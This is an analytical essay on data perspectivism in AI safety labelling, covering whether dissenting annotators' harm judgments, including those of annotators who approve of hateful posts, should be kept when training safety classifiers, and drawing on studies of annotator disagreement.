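# Data perspectivism and safety labels: whether every annotator's view of harm should be preserved

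## Safety labels, disagreement and what it means to preserve a view

Data perspectivism is the view in machine learning that when people label the same item differently, developers should keep the differences. Developers ordinarily settle on one answer and discard the rest, but perspectivists hold that the differences often carry information about the item or the people judging it. Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* and found that much of the work concerns abusive and toxic language. An awkward case for perspectivism arises here when an annotator calls a hateful post harmless because he agrees with it. Whether perspectivism requires developers to keep his answer depends on what a safety label is and what it means to keep one.

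### How people make safety labels

A safety label is someone's judgment, usually "safe" or "unsafe", of whether a text, an image or a chatbot's answer is harmful. Annotators, the people who give these labels, may be crowd workers, a company's own staff or volunteers. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, break the usual procedure into four steps. A team collects items, fixes the set of labels annotators may choose from, has the annotators judge the items, and combines the answers to each item into one, a step called aggregation. A majority vote is the fastest and cheapest way to get rid of disagreement and, according to Cabitza and colleagues, the most common. Teams can also train annotators until they answer alike or have them argue a case out.

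*ShieldCLIP* (2026), a paper on filtering harmful content in models that handle both pictures and text, still settles disagreement by majority vote. Twenty annotators checked 1,000 captioned images, with three annotators assigned to each, and the majority decided the final label. A caption that two of the three find harmful therefore gets the same label as one that all three find harmful. The researchers then compared machine-produced labels with the majority labels, so a machine label that matched only the outvoted annotator's view would count as an error. The machine labels matched the majority for 86% of captions and 81% of images.

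Developers use safety labels to train classifiers that screen a chatbot's conversations. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small NVIDIA model that takes a user's request, any attached image and the chatbot's reply, and returns SAFE or UNSAFE, with a list of harm categories if the developer wants it. Its training data combine human labels with existing public datasets and machine-written examples. Developers can also use safety labels to train the chatbot itself, or to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's candidate answers so that further training favours the better ones. They hold back some labels for testing. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the labels can reflect annotators' cultural backgrounds, their reading of the policy and fatigue, even with guidelines and quality checks.

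Disagreement can also be lost when one dataset reuses another's labels. The classifier in *GLiGuard* (2026) learned from human safe and unsafe labels that another team had published. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then sorted the unsafe items into 14 kinds of harm, while every item labelled "safe" was tagged "benign" without further review. If someone had objected to a "safe" label in the first dataset, the second would carry over the label but not the objection. In *ProGuard* (2025), AI models annotated the data and decided labels by majority vote, and people checked a sample of 300 items.

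People disagree a great deal about harm, at least on hard cases. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 annotators judge images that a text-to-image system had made in response to 1,000 prompts, with 20 to 30 annotators for each image. Agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This figure overstates disagreement in ordinary traffic, because the team picked images on which earlier annotators were split, but hard cases are the ones developers need labels for. One question that divided annotators in another dataset was about which tools or objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents, something either a nurse or a person in danger might ask.

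### Weak and strong, descriptive and prescriptive

Cabitza and colleagues distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. A team practises weak perspectivism when it collects many annotators' labels for each item, even if it later reduces them to one. On their account, a meeting of experts would count, provided everyone could speak before the group settled on an answer. Strong perspectivism requires the team to keep all the labels when it trains and evaluates the model. The simplest method is to copy each item into the training data once for every label it received, so an item that four annotators call unsafe and one calls safe appears four times as unsafe and once as safe. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) lists several more elaborate methods, such as modelling each annotator separately.

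Some later writers also use the two terms for beliefs about whether there is a correct answer. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a paper on how people read political images, equates weak perspectivism with the belief that a correct answer exists and some annotators come closer to it, and strong perspectivism with the belief that several answers are valid at once. But a team may be certain that a message is a threat, whatever anyone thinks of it, and still train on every label because it wants a model that can predict how often people will fail to notice a threat. For questions of safety, the procedural definition, which concerns only how labels are used, is more useful because it leaves open whether the dissenting annotator is right.

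Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call annotation descriptive when the instructions invite annotators to give their own view, and prescriptive when the instructions have them apply a belief that someone else has written down. Their descriptive prompt is "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Their prescriptive prompt, which comes with detailed guidelines, is "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?"

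When a team asks annotators for their personal views of harm, it is looking for differences in their answers. Some of those differences will be mistakes, though, and Röttger and colleagues admit that mistakes are hard to tell from sincere views. If the team instead gives annotators a rule to apply, disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear, and the team has a problem to fix.

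Studies of harm use both kinds of design. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) took the descriptive approach in *PluriHarms*. They asked 100 people to rate the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100, gave them one example for each end of the scale (a question about the weather in Seattle and a question about trafficking children), and told them to rate everything else by their own values and judgment. The self-harm question above comes from this set. *HateDay* (2024), a study of hate speech on Twitter, took the prescriptive approach. Its 36 annotators, three for each language or country, were told to follow long written guidelines strictly, and a majority vote settled any remaining disagreement.

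Frenda and colleagues reasonably class perspectivist annotation as descriptive, but whether a team asks for opinions or sets a rule is a separate choice from whether it keeps every label. A team can ask for personal opinions and then take a majority vote, which Röttger and colleagues regard as self-defeating. It can also set a rule and keep every label to study where the rule fails. Röttger and colleagues think it is worse still to leave the choice between opinions and a rule unmade, as they thought most dataset creators had done. The annotators for *ShieldCLIP* had to decide whether a caption "contains harmful or inappropriate content". One annotator could answer from personal opinion and another by applying a rule, and both could give the same answer.

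### What an annotator may mean by "unsafe"

An annotator who marks a photograph of a road accident as unsafe may mean that it distresses her, that it breaks a norm or a rule (such as a website's ban on gore), or that a system should not show it to people. "Safe" is equally ambiguous. It can mean that the picture does not bother her, that no rule forbids it, or that a system may show it. These judgments don't imply one another. A person can find a picture upsetting, know of no rule against it and want newspapers to print it.

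Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, showed 56 participants 20 German tweets about refugees and asked whether each was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6. The 31 participants who were given no definition called 40.3% of the tweets hate speech but wanted only 17.6% banned, so they would have left up more than half of what they considered hate speech. The other 25, who saw Twitter's rule above every tweet, called 32.6% hate speech and wanted the same share banned. Their answers to the two questions differed in only 18 of 500 cases. The average offensiveness rating was similar in both groups, at 3.42 without the rule and 3.49 with it.

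With so few people and tweets, the exact percentages deserve little weight, and the drop in tweets called hate speech could easily be chance. The rise in calls for a ban is harder to explain by chance. It looks as if the rule led annotators to treat breaking the norm as grounds for removal by Twitter, without changing how offended they felt. If so, a developer may learn very little about whether an item hurt an annotator from the fact that she labelled it "unsafe" under a written policy.

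Newer work separates some of these judgments again. Rastogi and colleagues asked annotators "How harmful do you find this?" and also how harmful others would find it, and the scores for harm to oneself were lower on average. An annotator who can give only one label has to choose between those two judgments. In *TWGuard* (2026), a study of safety filters adapted to a local language setting, annotators distinguished prompts that a filter should block from sensitive ones that the chatbot should handle. These sensitive prompts may be troubling, but a careful answer to them does more good than no answer.

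### Four points at which a view can survive or vanish

An annotator's dissent can be lost when a team collects labels, publishes the dataset or trains a model, or when the finished system acts. Dissent preserved at one stage can still be lost at the next.

Some views never enter the dataset. Annotators for *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) had to complete training in the project's categories of harm, label a trial batch and pass a strict exam before their work counted. This screening keeps out careless annotators, but it may also keep out people who understood the categories and thought they were wrong.

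Perspectivists have pressed hardest for the publication of individual labels. Frenda and colleagues endorse releasing each annotator's label with some information about who gave it, so that others can at least see the disagreement, but they found only a few datasets that include information about the annotators. Publishing a label also does not ensure that later analysis or evaluation will preserve it. Rastogi and colleagues kept the answers of annotators who failed their attention checks in the public data but excluded them from their main results. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023), an entry in a competition on learning from disagreement, describes an earlier method that learns to predict each annotator's label separately but merges the predictions into one to measure performance.

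*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes the fullest worked example, a set of Polish safety filters. More than 1,500 volunteers gave over 60,000 ratings to 6,885 texts, seven or eight ratings to a text, in five categories such as hate and self-harm. The team regards disagreement as information and declines to report the usual agreement statistics because these assume a single right answer. It trains the filters on soft labels. The target for each text is the share of annotators who put it in a category, so every annotator's rating counts at this stage. If 66% call a text hateful, the filter learns to output 0.66.

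Testing requires yes-or-no labels, however, so the team treats a text as hateful only if at least 60% of its annotators said so, and converts the filter's output to a yes at a threshold of 0.5. If four of seven annotators call a text hateful, the training target is 4/7, or about 0.57. A filter that had learned this target perfectly would output 0.57 and flag the text, but the test would record a false alarm because 57% is below 60%. The three annotators who did not call the text hateful therefore determine its test label. If one annotator in eight calls a text hateful, her label affects training by raising the target from 0 to 0.125, but a filter that reproduces this target will never flag the text at a threshold of 0.5. Whoever installs the filter may change the threshold, and at 0.1 her label alone would be enough to flag the text.

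When the same team compared its filters with rival ones on 3,000 real user prompts, it resolved disagreements between annotators. Two annotators applied each filter's written categories to the texts that any filter had flagged, and a third settled their disputes. There is nothing wrong with this, but it means that "preserves disagreement" describes how the team collected Bielik Guard's training data, not how it made this comparison.

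People can agree on a label and still act on it differently. The filters in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) have a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe, which keeps the uncertainty visible. Whoever chooses the filter's mode then decides whether controversial items are treated as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

### Two directions of dissent

An annotator can disagree with the majority by labelling as unsafe something most consider safe, or the reverse. The usual example in favour of perspectivism is a minority unsafe label. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly simulated drawing five answers from one ethnic group and five from everyone else, and looked for images that the group's average would mark as unsafe and the others' average as safe. Among the 450 images that concerned bias, they found between 24 and 28 such images for each of the South Asian, Latinx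 and Black groups. A vote in which these annotators are outnumbered would tend to label those images safe.

An annotator who is outvoted in marking a post safe can also correct the majority. Röttger and colleagues cite findings that annotators who are not Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. On a panel mostly of such annotators, the one person who knows the dialect may be alone in marking a friendly remark safe, and she is right about what the speaker meant. But if a post calls for driving an ethnic minority out of the country, four annotators may mark it unsafe while a fifth, who wants the minority gone, marks it safe.

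In the data, his label is identical to hers. Either one turns an otherwise unanimous verdict into a soft label of 0.8 unsafe and 0.2 safe, and both would be kept or lost at the same points for the same reasons. The definition of strong perspectivism makes no exception for either annotator and does not distinguish dissent toward "safe" from dissent toward "unsafe". Much of the appeal of keeping dissent comes from people who notice harm that others overlook. This leaves open whether a method that keeps their labels must also keep those of people who see the harm and do not mind it.

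## The case for keeping every annotator's view of harm

Perspectivist researchers make their central charge in the Perspectivist Data Manifesto, an online appeal to people who build and publish datasets: "Aggregation and harmonization destroy any personal opinion, nuance, and rich linguistic knowledge" that come from annotators' different backgrounds (quoted in Valette, 2024, *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*). Harmonization here means getting annotators to agree on one label, often through discussion. Valette thinks perspectivists mistake sincerity for truth, but he accepts that dominant members of a group can push minority opinions aside in such a discussion.

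The Manifesto's requests are milder than its criticism. According to Frenda and colleagues, who circulated the Manifesto, its requests were that readers stop publishing language datasets with only aggregated labels, promote perspectivist methods, and send in links to relevant papers and datasets. A developer could meet the first request and still train a safety filter on the majority vote. Perspectivists need further arguments for making the filter reflect dissenting views, and they have several.

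### Items with no single right label

One argument is that some questions have no single right answer, so a vote can't find one. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) listed seven beliefs about annotation that they considered myths: that every item has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, that detailed guidelines help, that one annotator per item is enough, that experts do better, that all examples deserve equal treatment, and that labels stay valid forever.

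Aroyo and Welty's evidence came mostly from medical text. Annotators read a sentence with two highlighted terms and chose the relation it expressed between them. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, given to patients with kidney failure, to signs of a disease. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect". The two relations have different definitions, but neither experts nor lay annotators could tell which one the sentence expressed. Aroyo and Welty concluded that the correct reading was a matter of opinion.

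They also found that stricter guidelines produced more agreement without better labels. One set of guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere to escape the chaos in the nation's capital counted as locating her in the capital. Annotators who follow such a rule will agree even if they all think the answer is silly. The same could happen with a written safety policy, and a developer who looked only at the agreement score would not notice.

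Some safety questions also have no single answer. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user wished a chatbot a happy 4th of July and promised to set off fireworks for it, and the chatbot cheerfully joined in. Trust and safety experts, who write and oversee safety rules for AI systems, labelled the exchange unsafe because it discussed regulated goods. But firework laws differ between American states, so whether the chatbot was encouraging anything illegal depends on where the user lives, which a single label doesn't show.

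Annotators may disagree about a post that calls for driving an ethnic minority out of the country, even when they understand it in exactly the same way. Aroyo and Welty's closest example to a morally loaded label is Osama bin Laden, whom they suppose annotators would have called a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001. They consider both labels valid for their time and use the example to argue that teams should keep collecting new labels. The example doesn't cover what a team should do with an annotator who still calls him a hero.

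Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) review research from seven computing venues, call it a fallacy to treat human disagreement as technical noise, and describe a "consensus trap" in annotation. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, in *Position*, argue that people and technologies construct every ground truth (the labels that developers treat as correct), and that researchers should discuss the choices involved. This is a good reason to disclose how a team arrived at its labels but a weaker reason to keep all of them, because people can construct a standard well or badly.

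### Disagreement as a sign of a borderline case

Disagreement is useful even to a team that believes in right answers. In an example from Aroyo and Welty, every annotator chose "treats" as the relation between antibiotics and typhus when a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for the disease. Annotators split on a second sentence, which said that people had used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply, and their disagreement showed that the sentence was vague.

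Aroyo and Welty turned this into a clarity score, which treats the counts for each possible answer as a list of numbers, or vector, and measures how closely the vector points towards a single answer. With a two-option safety label, an item that four annotators call unsafe and one calls safe would score 4/√(4² + 1²), or about 0.97. Unanimity would give 1, a three-to-two split about 0.83, and an even split about 0.71. They give unclear sentences less weight in training and penalise a system less for getting them wrong.

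Cabitza and colleagues see a similar benefit for a system's users. A system that conveys uncertainty can be more useful on borderline cases than one that always gives a confident verdict, and users may be less inclined to follow it blindly. For instance, if a post divided annotators, a safety filter could send it to a human moderator.

The score measures how much annotators disagree but not why, which is a problem for safety. If one annotator in five approved of a hateful post, the score would hardly change. If two in five did, the post would look about as unclear as one whose wording is hard to interpret, and the filter would learn less from explicit hatred because some annotators liked it. The argument from borderline cases therefore supports recording that annotators disagreed, but a developer needs to know something about their reasons before deciding that the item is borderline.

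### Whose opinion the majority vote represents

Cabitza and colleagues also object that a majority vote ratifies the opinion of the larger group and presents it as objective advice. A machine-learning system then puts the perceptions of a few annotators in front of a great many users. They want perspectivism to give a voice to people who hold a minority view or feel intimidated in a group discussion.

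Cabitza and colleagues give evidence from two studies that majority labels can represent people badly. In a radiology study, 13 experts diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority decision on more than 89% of them. In an emotion-recognition study, annotators on average agreed with the majority less than half the time. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that in both studies the majority labels represented everyone poorly or expressed the judgments of very few.

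In the radiology study, every expert was in the minority on a fair number of images, and no expert agreed with the full set of majority labels. This doesn't show that the majority was wrong. If 13 radiologists gave yes-or-no readings, each was right on 85% of images, and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right on more than 99% of images, but each radiologist would still disagree with it on about 15%. Figures like those in the study could therefore come from a very accurate majority vote.

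How the example applies to harm depends on what a safety label is for. If a developer wants to know how annotators feel about a post, a label that matches few people's feelings fails. If the developer wants to know whether the post threatens someone, the majority may judge better than any individual, as it may when radiologists read a scan. A later test or operation can sometimes show which radiologists were right, but developers seldom have a similar way to check a judgment that a remark is degrading.

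The calculation also assumes that annotators make unrelated mistakes, which is often doubtful for harm. If most annotators have never come across a coded insult, they will all miss it. Adding more people like them makes the majority larger without making it more likely to be right. I think this is the best reason to worry about a dominant group, and it holds even if some opinions are better than others. It also explains why Cabitza and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators who differ in origin, culture, expertise and skills.

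### What people exposed to a harm may know

In safety work, people who have lived with a harm may recognise it where other annotators all miss it. Wang and colleagues cite a study of images on Twitter in which community members identified gang-related items that social work graduate students had missed despite specific training on gangs.

Wang and colleagues draw on Donna Haraway's idea that knowledge is situated, meaning that what people know depends on their bodies, social position and history. On this view, trust and safety experts know a company's policies and how to turn them into requirements for a model. Crowd workers know from their own lives how a remark can hurt. Wang and colleagues propose treating disagreements between the two groups' labels as differences in expertise, rather than assuming, as developers usually do, that the crowd workers got it wrong.

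They tested how far the groups differ on 350 conversations from DICES, a dataset about how different people judge chatbot safety. People had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable, and annotators judged its last reply. The team excluded 19 American crowd workers whose answers looked careless, such as those who worked implausibly fast or answered the same way for every conversation, and analyzed the remaining 104. The experts supplied one label for each conversation.

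One exchange shows why annotators' experience matters. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied "Great!" and promised to be there when the user returned. Among Black annotators, 71% called this unsafe, as did 70% of Latine, 59% of Asian and 44% of White annotators. The experts also called it unsafe, but a mostly White panel could easily have voted it safe.

This is a single conversation, though, and each group had fewer than 30 people. Across the whole dataset, the groups differed little in how well they agreed with the experts, and the small gap for White annotators may not be robust. This weak overall pattern suggests that a developer can't assume an annotator's ethnicity will predict her safety labels. It doesn't refute the argument, because an average can miss a few conversations where background matters a great deal.

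The overall disagreements give less support to the claim that crowd workers catch what experts miss. Of the 119 conversations on which the crowd majority and the experts disagreed, the experts called about 105 unsafe and the crowd only about 14. When a user asked why Asian people were "so scrawny", the chatbot said it might not be the best one to ask and asked why the user wanted to know. The experts considered the exchange biased, while 70 of the 104 crowd workers called it safe. Those workers may have thought the chatbot handled a rude question acceptably, or they may not have minded the question, but the labels don't show which.

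These totals use the crowd's majority vote, so they don't show when crowd workers saw a harm but were outvoted. They are therefore stronger evidence against trusting the majority than against listening to individual dissenters, and perspectivists could fairly cite them in support.

In *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2024) go further and ask developers to treat a range of perspectives as "legitimate alternatives to the gold standard", the expert labels that developers usually use to check other annotators' labels. They decline to call any label correct, and argue that developers should not remove data only because it disagrees with experts. Crowd and expert labels differ systematically on sexist conversations, and they take this as evidence that experts lack some of the crowd's experience.

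A consistent difference between the crowd workers and the experts suggests that the crowd workers weren't answering at random, but it can't show that they knew something the experts didn't. In the 2023 analysis, the experts cited bias about gender or sexuality more often than the crowd workers did (11.5% against 2.8%). The crowd workers may have understood the remarks better, or they may have been more tolerant of sexism.

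Experience can also mislead. Aroyo and Welty found that medical experts were far more likely than lay annotators to read a relation into a sentence that didn't express it, if they already knew the relation was true. Someone who has often been the target of abuse may likewise hear a threat in a remark that contains none. But she may equally be the only annotator who has understood the remark. Her experience makes her label worth investigating, but it doesn't guarantee that the label is right.

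Wang and colleagues sensibly suggest that experts supply the labels that depend on current company policy, and that crowd workers supply those that reflect wider social ideas of safety or the ideas of particular groups. But dividing the work by knowledge is hard to reconcile with the principle that every view counts the same. If developers should listen to a Black annotator about lynching because she is likely to know more about it, they have a reason to give her label extra weight. That doesn't give them a reason to preserve the label of someone who knows what lynching was and finds a joke about it funny.

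### Whether every view is meant to count equally

Some perspectivist statements sound as if every view should count equally. Cabitza and colleagues describe weak perspectivism as taking account of several perspectives, "ideally the judgments of all, equally". Frenda and colleagues describe a shared concern with "giving the same weight to all voices". Read literally, these phrases include annotators who approve of a hateful post.

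The same researchers recommend less egalitarian procedures. Weak perspectivism lets a team reduce the labels for each item to one, so an annotator's view may be missing from the result even though her vote counted equally. Cabitza and colleagues also allow votes to be weighted by each annotator's confidence or accuracy. One way they suggest to estimate accuracy is to compare an annotator with the majority of the others. Under that method, an annotator who understood a dialect that the others misread would have her vote count for less each time she correctly disagreed with them.

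Aroyo and Welty want to capture "the range of reasonable interpretations", but they try to remove annotators who do poor work. They look for annotators who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other annotator either. Before doing this, they set aside the least clear sentences so that annotators aren't penalized for being assigned them. In their experiments, these measures were more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality workers.

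Removing annotators who agree with nobody may work well for medical sentences, where such a person is probably guessing. For judgments of harm, it could remove the only annotator from a targeted group while keeping several who share a prejudice, because they agree with one another. Cabitza and colleagues' suggestion that teams might look for the "largest coherent minorities" among annotators has the same weakness, since annotators who are hostile to refugees can also agree with one another.

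Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that some dissent is worthless because it comes from errors such as inattention or negligence. They list separating error from subjectivity as an open problem, and ask when it is possible at all. Frenda and colleagues similarly distinguish noise, caused by inattention or a badly designed task, from valid disagreement, caused by subjectivity, ambiguity or difficulty.

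Solving that problem would help with careless annotators, but not with the one who wants an ethnic minority gone. He may have read the post carefully, understood it and given his sincere opinion. A perfect method for removing errors would keep his label and discard that of an annotator who pressed "safe" by accident. A team that relies only on the distinction between subjectivity and error has to treat his view as subjective, and therefore valid.

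When Cabitza and colleagues list the drawbacks of their approach, they don't mention annotators who endorse the harm they were asked to judge. The drawbacks they list are practical: recruiting many annotators takes time and money, standard machine-learning methods don't expect several labels for one item, and evaluation is harder without a single correct answer. These problems would apply equally to a dataset of X-rays.

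However, they recognise that groups of annotators can discriminate, and they propose using individual labels to detect it. They cite work on hate speech that grouped annotators by how similarly they labelled and found patterns connected with their social backgrounds. This is a reason to record even a hateful annotator's label, whether or not his opinion deserves respect. Suppose three of five annotators are hostile to a minority and label a post threatening that minority "safe". If the team publishes only the majority label, the post looks harmless and readers can't see that two annotators objected. If it publishes all five labels, along with the annotators' other labels, someone else can notice that the same three people keep excusing threats against that minority. This is a reason to keep their labels available to researchers, but it gives a developer no reason to train a safety filter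 to agree with them.

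## The case that harm is a shared norm and not an opinion

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue in *Subjective Isms?* that whether a post is racist is not a matter of opinion, so an annotator can be sincere and attentive and still be wrong. Their argument gives developers grounds for disregarding an annotator who approves of a hateful post, even if he didn't label it carelessly. They object that treating every annotator's view as valid gives equal standing to all positions on racism and sexism.

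### Hate and offence

Their argument concerns what they call isms, meaning prejudice, stereotyping or discrimination based on a personal characteristic, as in racism, sexism and homophobia. Annotation tasks often merge the question of whether a statement is sexist with the question of how much it offends the annotator. Offence is moral outrage or disgust, and only the annotator knows how much of it she feels. People take offence most readily over things that matter to them, so an American is more likely than a European to be offended when someone burns the American flag, and neither can correct the other about how offended to be.

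Cercas Curry and colleagues say that humour may be subjective, but they class racism and sexism with beauty, which they say is defined by a culture. Sexism, they argue, rests on stereotypes, which groups form collectively and their members know even when they don't believe them. Researchers can therefore catalogue a society's gender stereotypes, and whether a sentence draws on one depends on the society in which it was said, not on how a particular reader feels. On this view, a hate label has a right answer, but only for a particular place and time.

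Hate and offence don't always occur together. "Women need to be protected" may offend nobody on a panel and still imply that women are inferior. Burning a flag can enrage people without stereotyping anyone. If annotators have only one label for both, differences in how offended they are look like disagreement about whether the post is hateful, and researchers conclude that hate itself is subjective.

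Cercas Curry and colleagues also separate hate from the question of what a forum should allow. A gendered slur may be out of place in a public debate and acceptable in academic work on swearing, but they hold that it is hateful whether or not a reader would permit it. They count this as an advantage, because targeted communities can name discrimination without deciding what everyone else may read. However, if "unsafe" means that a chatbot should not produce a sentence, safety developers still have to decide whether a sexist sentence is unsafe, because a chatbot has to state a sexist stereotype to explain it to a student.

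The argument also covers only part of what developers mean by safety. A question about methods of self-harm, for example, involves no stereotype, so the claim that an annotator can be wrong about it must rest on something else, such as the injuries likely to follow from an answer.

### Why annotators miss or deny it

If hate labels have right answers, the amount of disagreement among annotators needs explaining. Cercas Curry and colleagues think much of it is really about offence, but they also describe several reasons annotators get the answer wrong, one of which is a lack of lived experience. They draw on standpoint theory, which ties what people know to their social position, to argue that annotators are largely competent only within their own experience, whatever their training. They cite Larimore and colleagues, who found that white annotators were far less competent than Black annotators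 at identifying anti-Black racism.

Some stereotypes are hard to recognise because they sound like praise or science. An annotator may read "Asians are high achievers" as a compliment, or "women are naturally more nurturing" as a biological fact, and not flag it as a stereotype.

Other annotators recognise the content but may not label it. As open homophobia has become less acceptable in many countries, people have grown reluctant to call a statement homophobic if they agree with it, because the word would then apply to them. Cercas Curry and colleagues add that some annotators may recognise abuse and choose to ignore it for political reasons.

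On this account, the man who labels a call to drive out an ethnic minority as safe is wrong, whether he fails to see the racism, avoids the word or denies what he sees. The woman who labels a friendly remark in her own dialect as safe may be right and the other four annotators wrong, because she alone has the experience to understand it. Strong perspectivism treats the two labels alike, but Cercas Curry and colleagues have a principled reason to treat them differently.

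A society can share a norm that the five people hired to annotate an item understand poorly, so treating harm as a shared norm does not justify majority vote. Cercas Curry and colleagues write that if a minority with the experience to recognise misogyny disagree with a majority who lack it, "that matters", and a team must not treat the conflicting answers as equal. They cite Gordon and colleagues, who try to find the correct minority perspective for each item, and Fleisig and colleagues, who assume that most annotators will probably fail to recognise the hate.

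This is hard to reconcile with their claim that differences between individual annotators are irrelevant to labelling isms because those differences reflect only how offended each person is. If white annotators miss racism because they lack experience of it, their disagreement with a Black annotator isn't about offence. On a panel with one Black member, that person's label reflects both the group difference they consider important and the individual difference they dismiss. They could more easily defend the narrower claim that an annotator's dissent doesn't make the post any less racist for him.

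Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend that teams label hate and offence separately and ask annotators whether a text refers to stereotypes about a particular group. They want teams to recruit people with relevant lived experience and to involve specialists, such as feminist scholars and activists, at every stage. They also want annotators to be able to say that they lack the experience to judge an item. Röttger and colleagues mention two earlier projects that recruited annotators in this way. In one, women journalists labelled harassment aimed at them, and for the other, Talat recruited feminist activists alongside crowd workers.

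The stereotype question would need revision before a team could use it. An annotator who answered it literally would miss a post saying only that a minority should leave the country, because it states no stereotype, and would flag a post condemning the belief that women belong at home, because it mentions one. Cercas Curry and colleagues also quote a broader United Nations definition of hate speech, which includes attacks on people for who they are and would cover the call for expulsion.

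### Sincerity and truth

Valette also makes an objection that doesn't depend on harm being a norm. He argues that perspectivists value annotators' sincerity and confuse it with truth. A sincere label shows what the annotator thinks, but we may learn little about the text from it. In his view, perspectivists now annotate annotators instead of texts. When Aroyo and Welty announced a "new theory of truth" based on measuring a crowd's interpretations, he replied that only the first of their seven myths concerned truth and that the other six were criticisms of method.

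Valette also compares perspectivism with the postmodern idea that all truths are equal, which he and others blame for post-truth politics. He grants that perspectivists don't claim to offer alternative scientific truths. The comparison is loose, because a researcher can keep five labels for a tweet without doubting scientific facts.

If sincerity is what counts, as Valette argues, then the annotator's condition matters too. He asks whether she is tired, hungry or worried about the future, and how long she has been working. A team that records her age and ethnicity, but not how many posts she has already labelled that day, may mistake the effects of exhaustion for a difference in perspective.

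His main ethical complaint is about working conditions. Annotation is repetitive, solitary and poorly paid, and it can repeatedly expose people to hateful material. Keeping every label does not change these conditions. He observes that the perspectivists' manifesto condemns what aggregation does to annotators' opinions but not the alienation of the work, and that it mentions pay only in a footnote.

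Valette proposes doing less of this work and having scholars build and analyse collections of text with software. For hate speech, he suggests collecting all the tweets of a known habitual hater, so that annotators don't have to judge explicitly hateful tweets one at a time. But someone still has to decide who counts as a habitual hater, and that decision needs a standard just as a label on a single tweet does. Valette gives good reasons to doubt that sincerity is enough to make a harm label true, but he doesn't explain what would be. Cercas Curry and colleagues at least propose an answer.

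### Writing the norm down

If a norm settles whether a post is hateful, the obvious way to collect labels is prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply a written rule. Röttger and colleagues tested how much difference a rule makes. They recruited 60 adults in the United Kingdom through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. All the groups labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. To get hard cases, the researchers chose tweets on which three annotators had split two to one in an earlier dataset. The majority had chosen "hateful" for half of these tweets and "not hateful" for the rest.

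The descriptive group gave their own opinions. The prescriptive group had to set their feelings aside and apply detailed guidelines. A control group also judged whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech, but saw only a short definition, which described it as abuse aimed at a protected group or at someone for belonging to one.

| Group | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance (Fleiss' kappa) |
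|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The descriptive group's 74% agreement is only modestly better than chance. Its kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%, given how often these annotators chose each answer. The detailed guidelines greatly improved agreement, but the short definition did not. Annotators given the short definition also disagreed about much the same tweets as those asked for their opinions, so Röttger and colleagues infer that they fell back on their own views.

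The control group's result poses a problem for Cercas Curry and colleagues' argument. If these annotators had shared a norm about such tweets, asking them about the criteria for hate speech rather than their own feelings should have brought their answers closer together. Cercas Curry and colleagues could fairly reply that the tweets were unusually contentious and that many of the annotators may have lacked the experience to judge them. Even so, annotators seem to have needed someone to write the norm down before they could all apply it.

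The experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy. Röttger and colleagues had no correct answers to check against and didn't believe there were any. They say of hate speech that "there is no single objective truth". Their reason for prescriptive annotation is practical, since a social media company needs a model that applies its content policy. A developer can therefore use a written rule while regarding harm as a matter of opinion. A written rule also has the advantage that people outside the company can read it and object.

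Guidelines can't cover every case. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages, and Röttger and colleagues point out that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Annotators use their own judgment where guidelines have gaps, and their biases may persist even where the guidelines are explicit. Cercas Curry and colleagues are more pessimistic and think that even thorough guidelines can't make up for experience that annotators lack.

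### Whose norm it is

A norm belongs to a group of people, and a dataset or chatbot may serve several groups. Röttger and colleagues cite an eight-country study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that views on the harmfulness of sexually explicit language varied strongly, while people in every country saw support for mass murder or human trafficking as very harmful. The choice of culture therefore hardly matters for the worst material, but it matters for much else, and a single chatbot used in all eight countries can't follow every local norm at once. Cercas Curry and colleagues say the right answer depends on the context in which someone makes a statement. That context is easier to identify for a politician's speech than for a chatbot's reply to a stranger in another country.

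Prejudiced societies are a harder case because Cercas Curry and colleagues use "norm" in two senses. Sometimes they mean a stereotype, such as a belief about how women ought to behave, and sometimes a society's view of what is acceptable to say. If acceptability were the test, a racist remark in a society that tolerates racism would break no norm, and the few annotators who objected would be mistaken. But the remark is racist however many people approve of it if the test is whether it draws on a racial stereotype.

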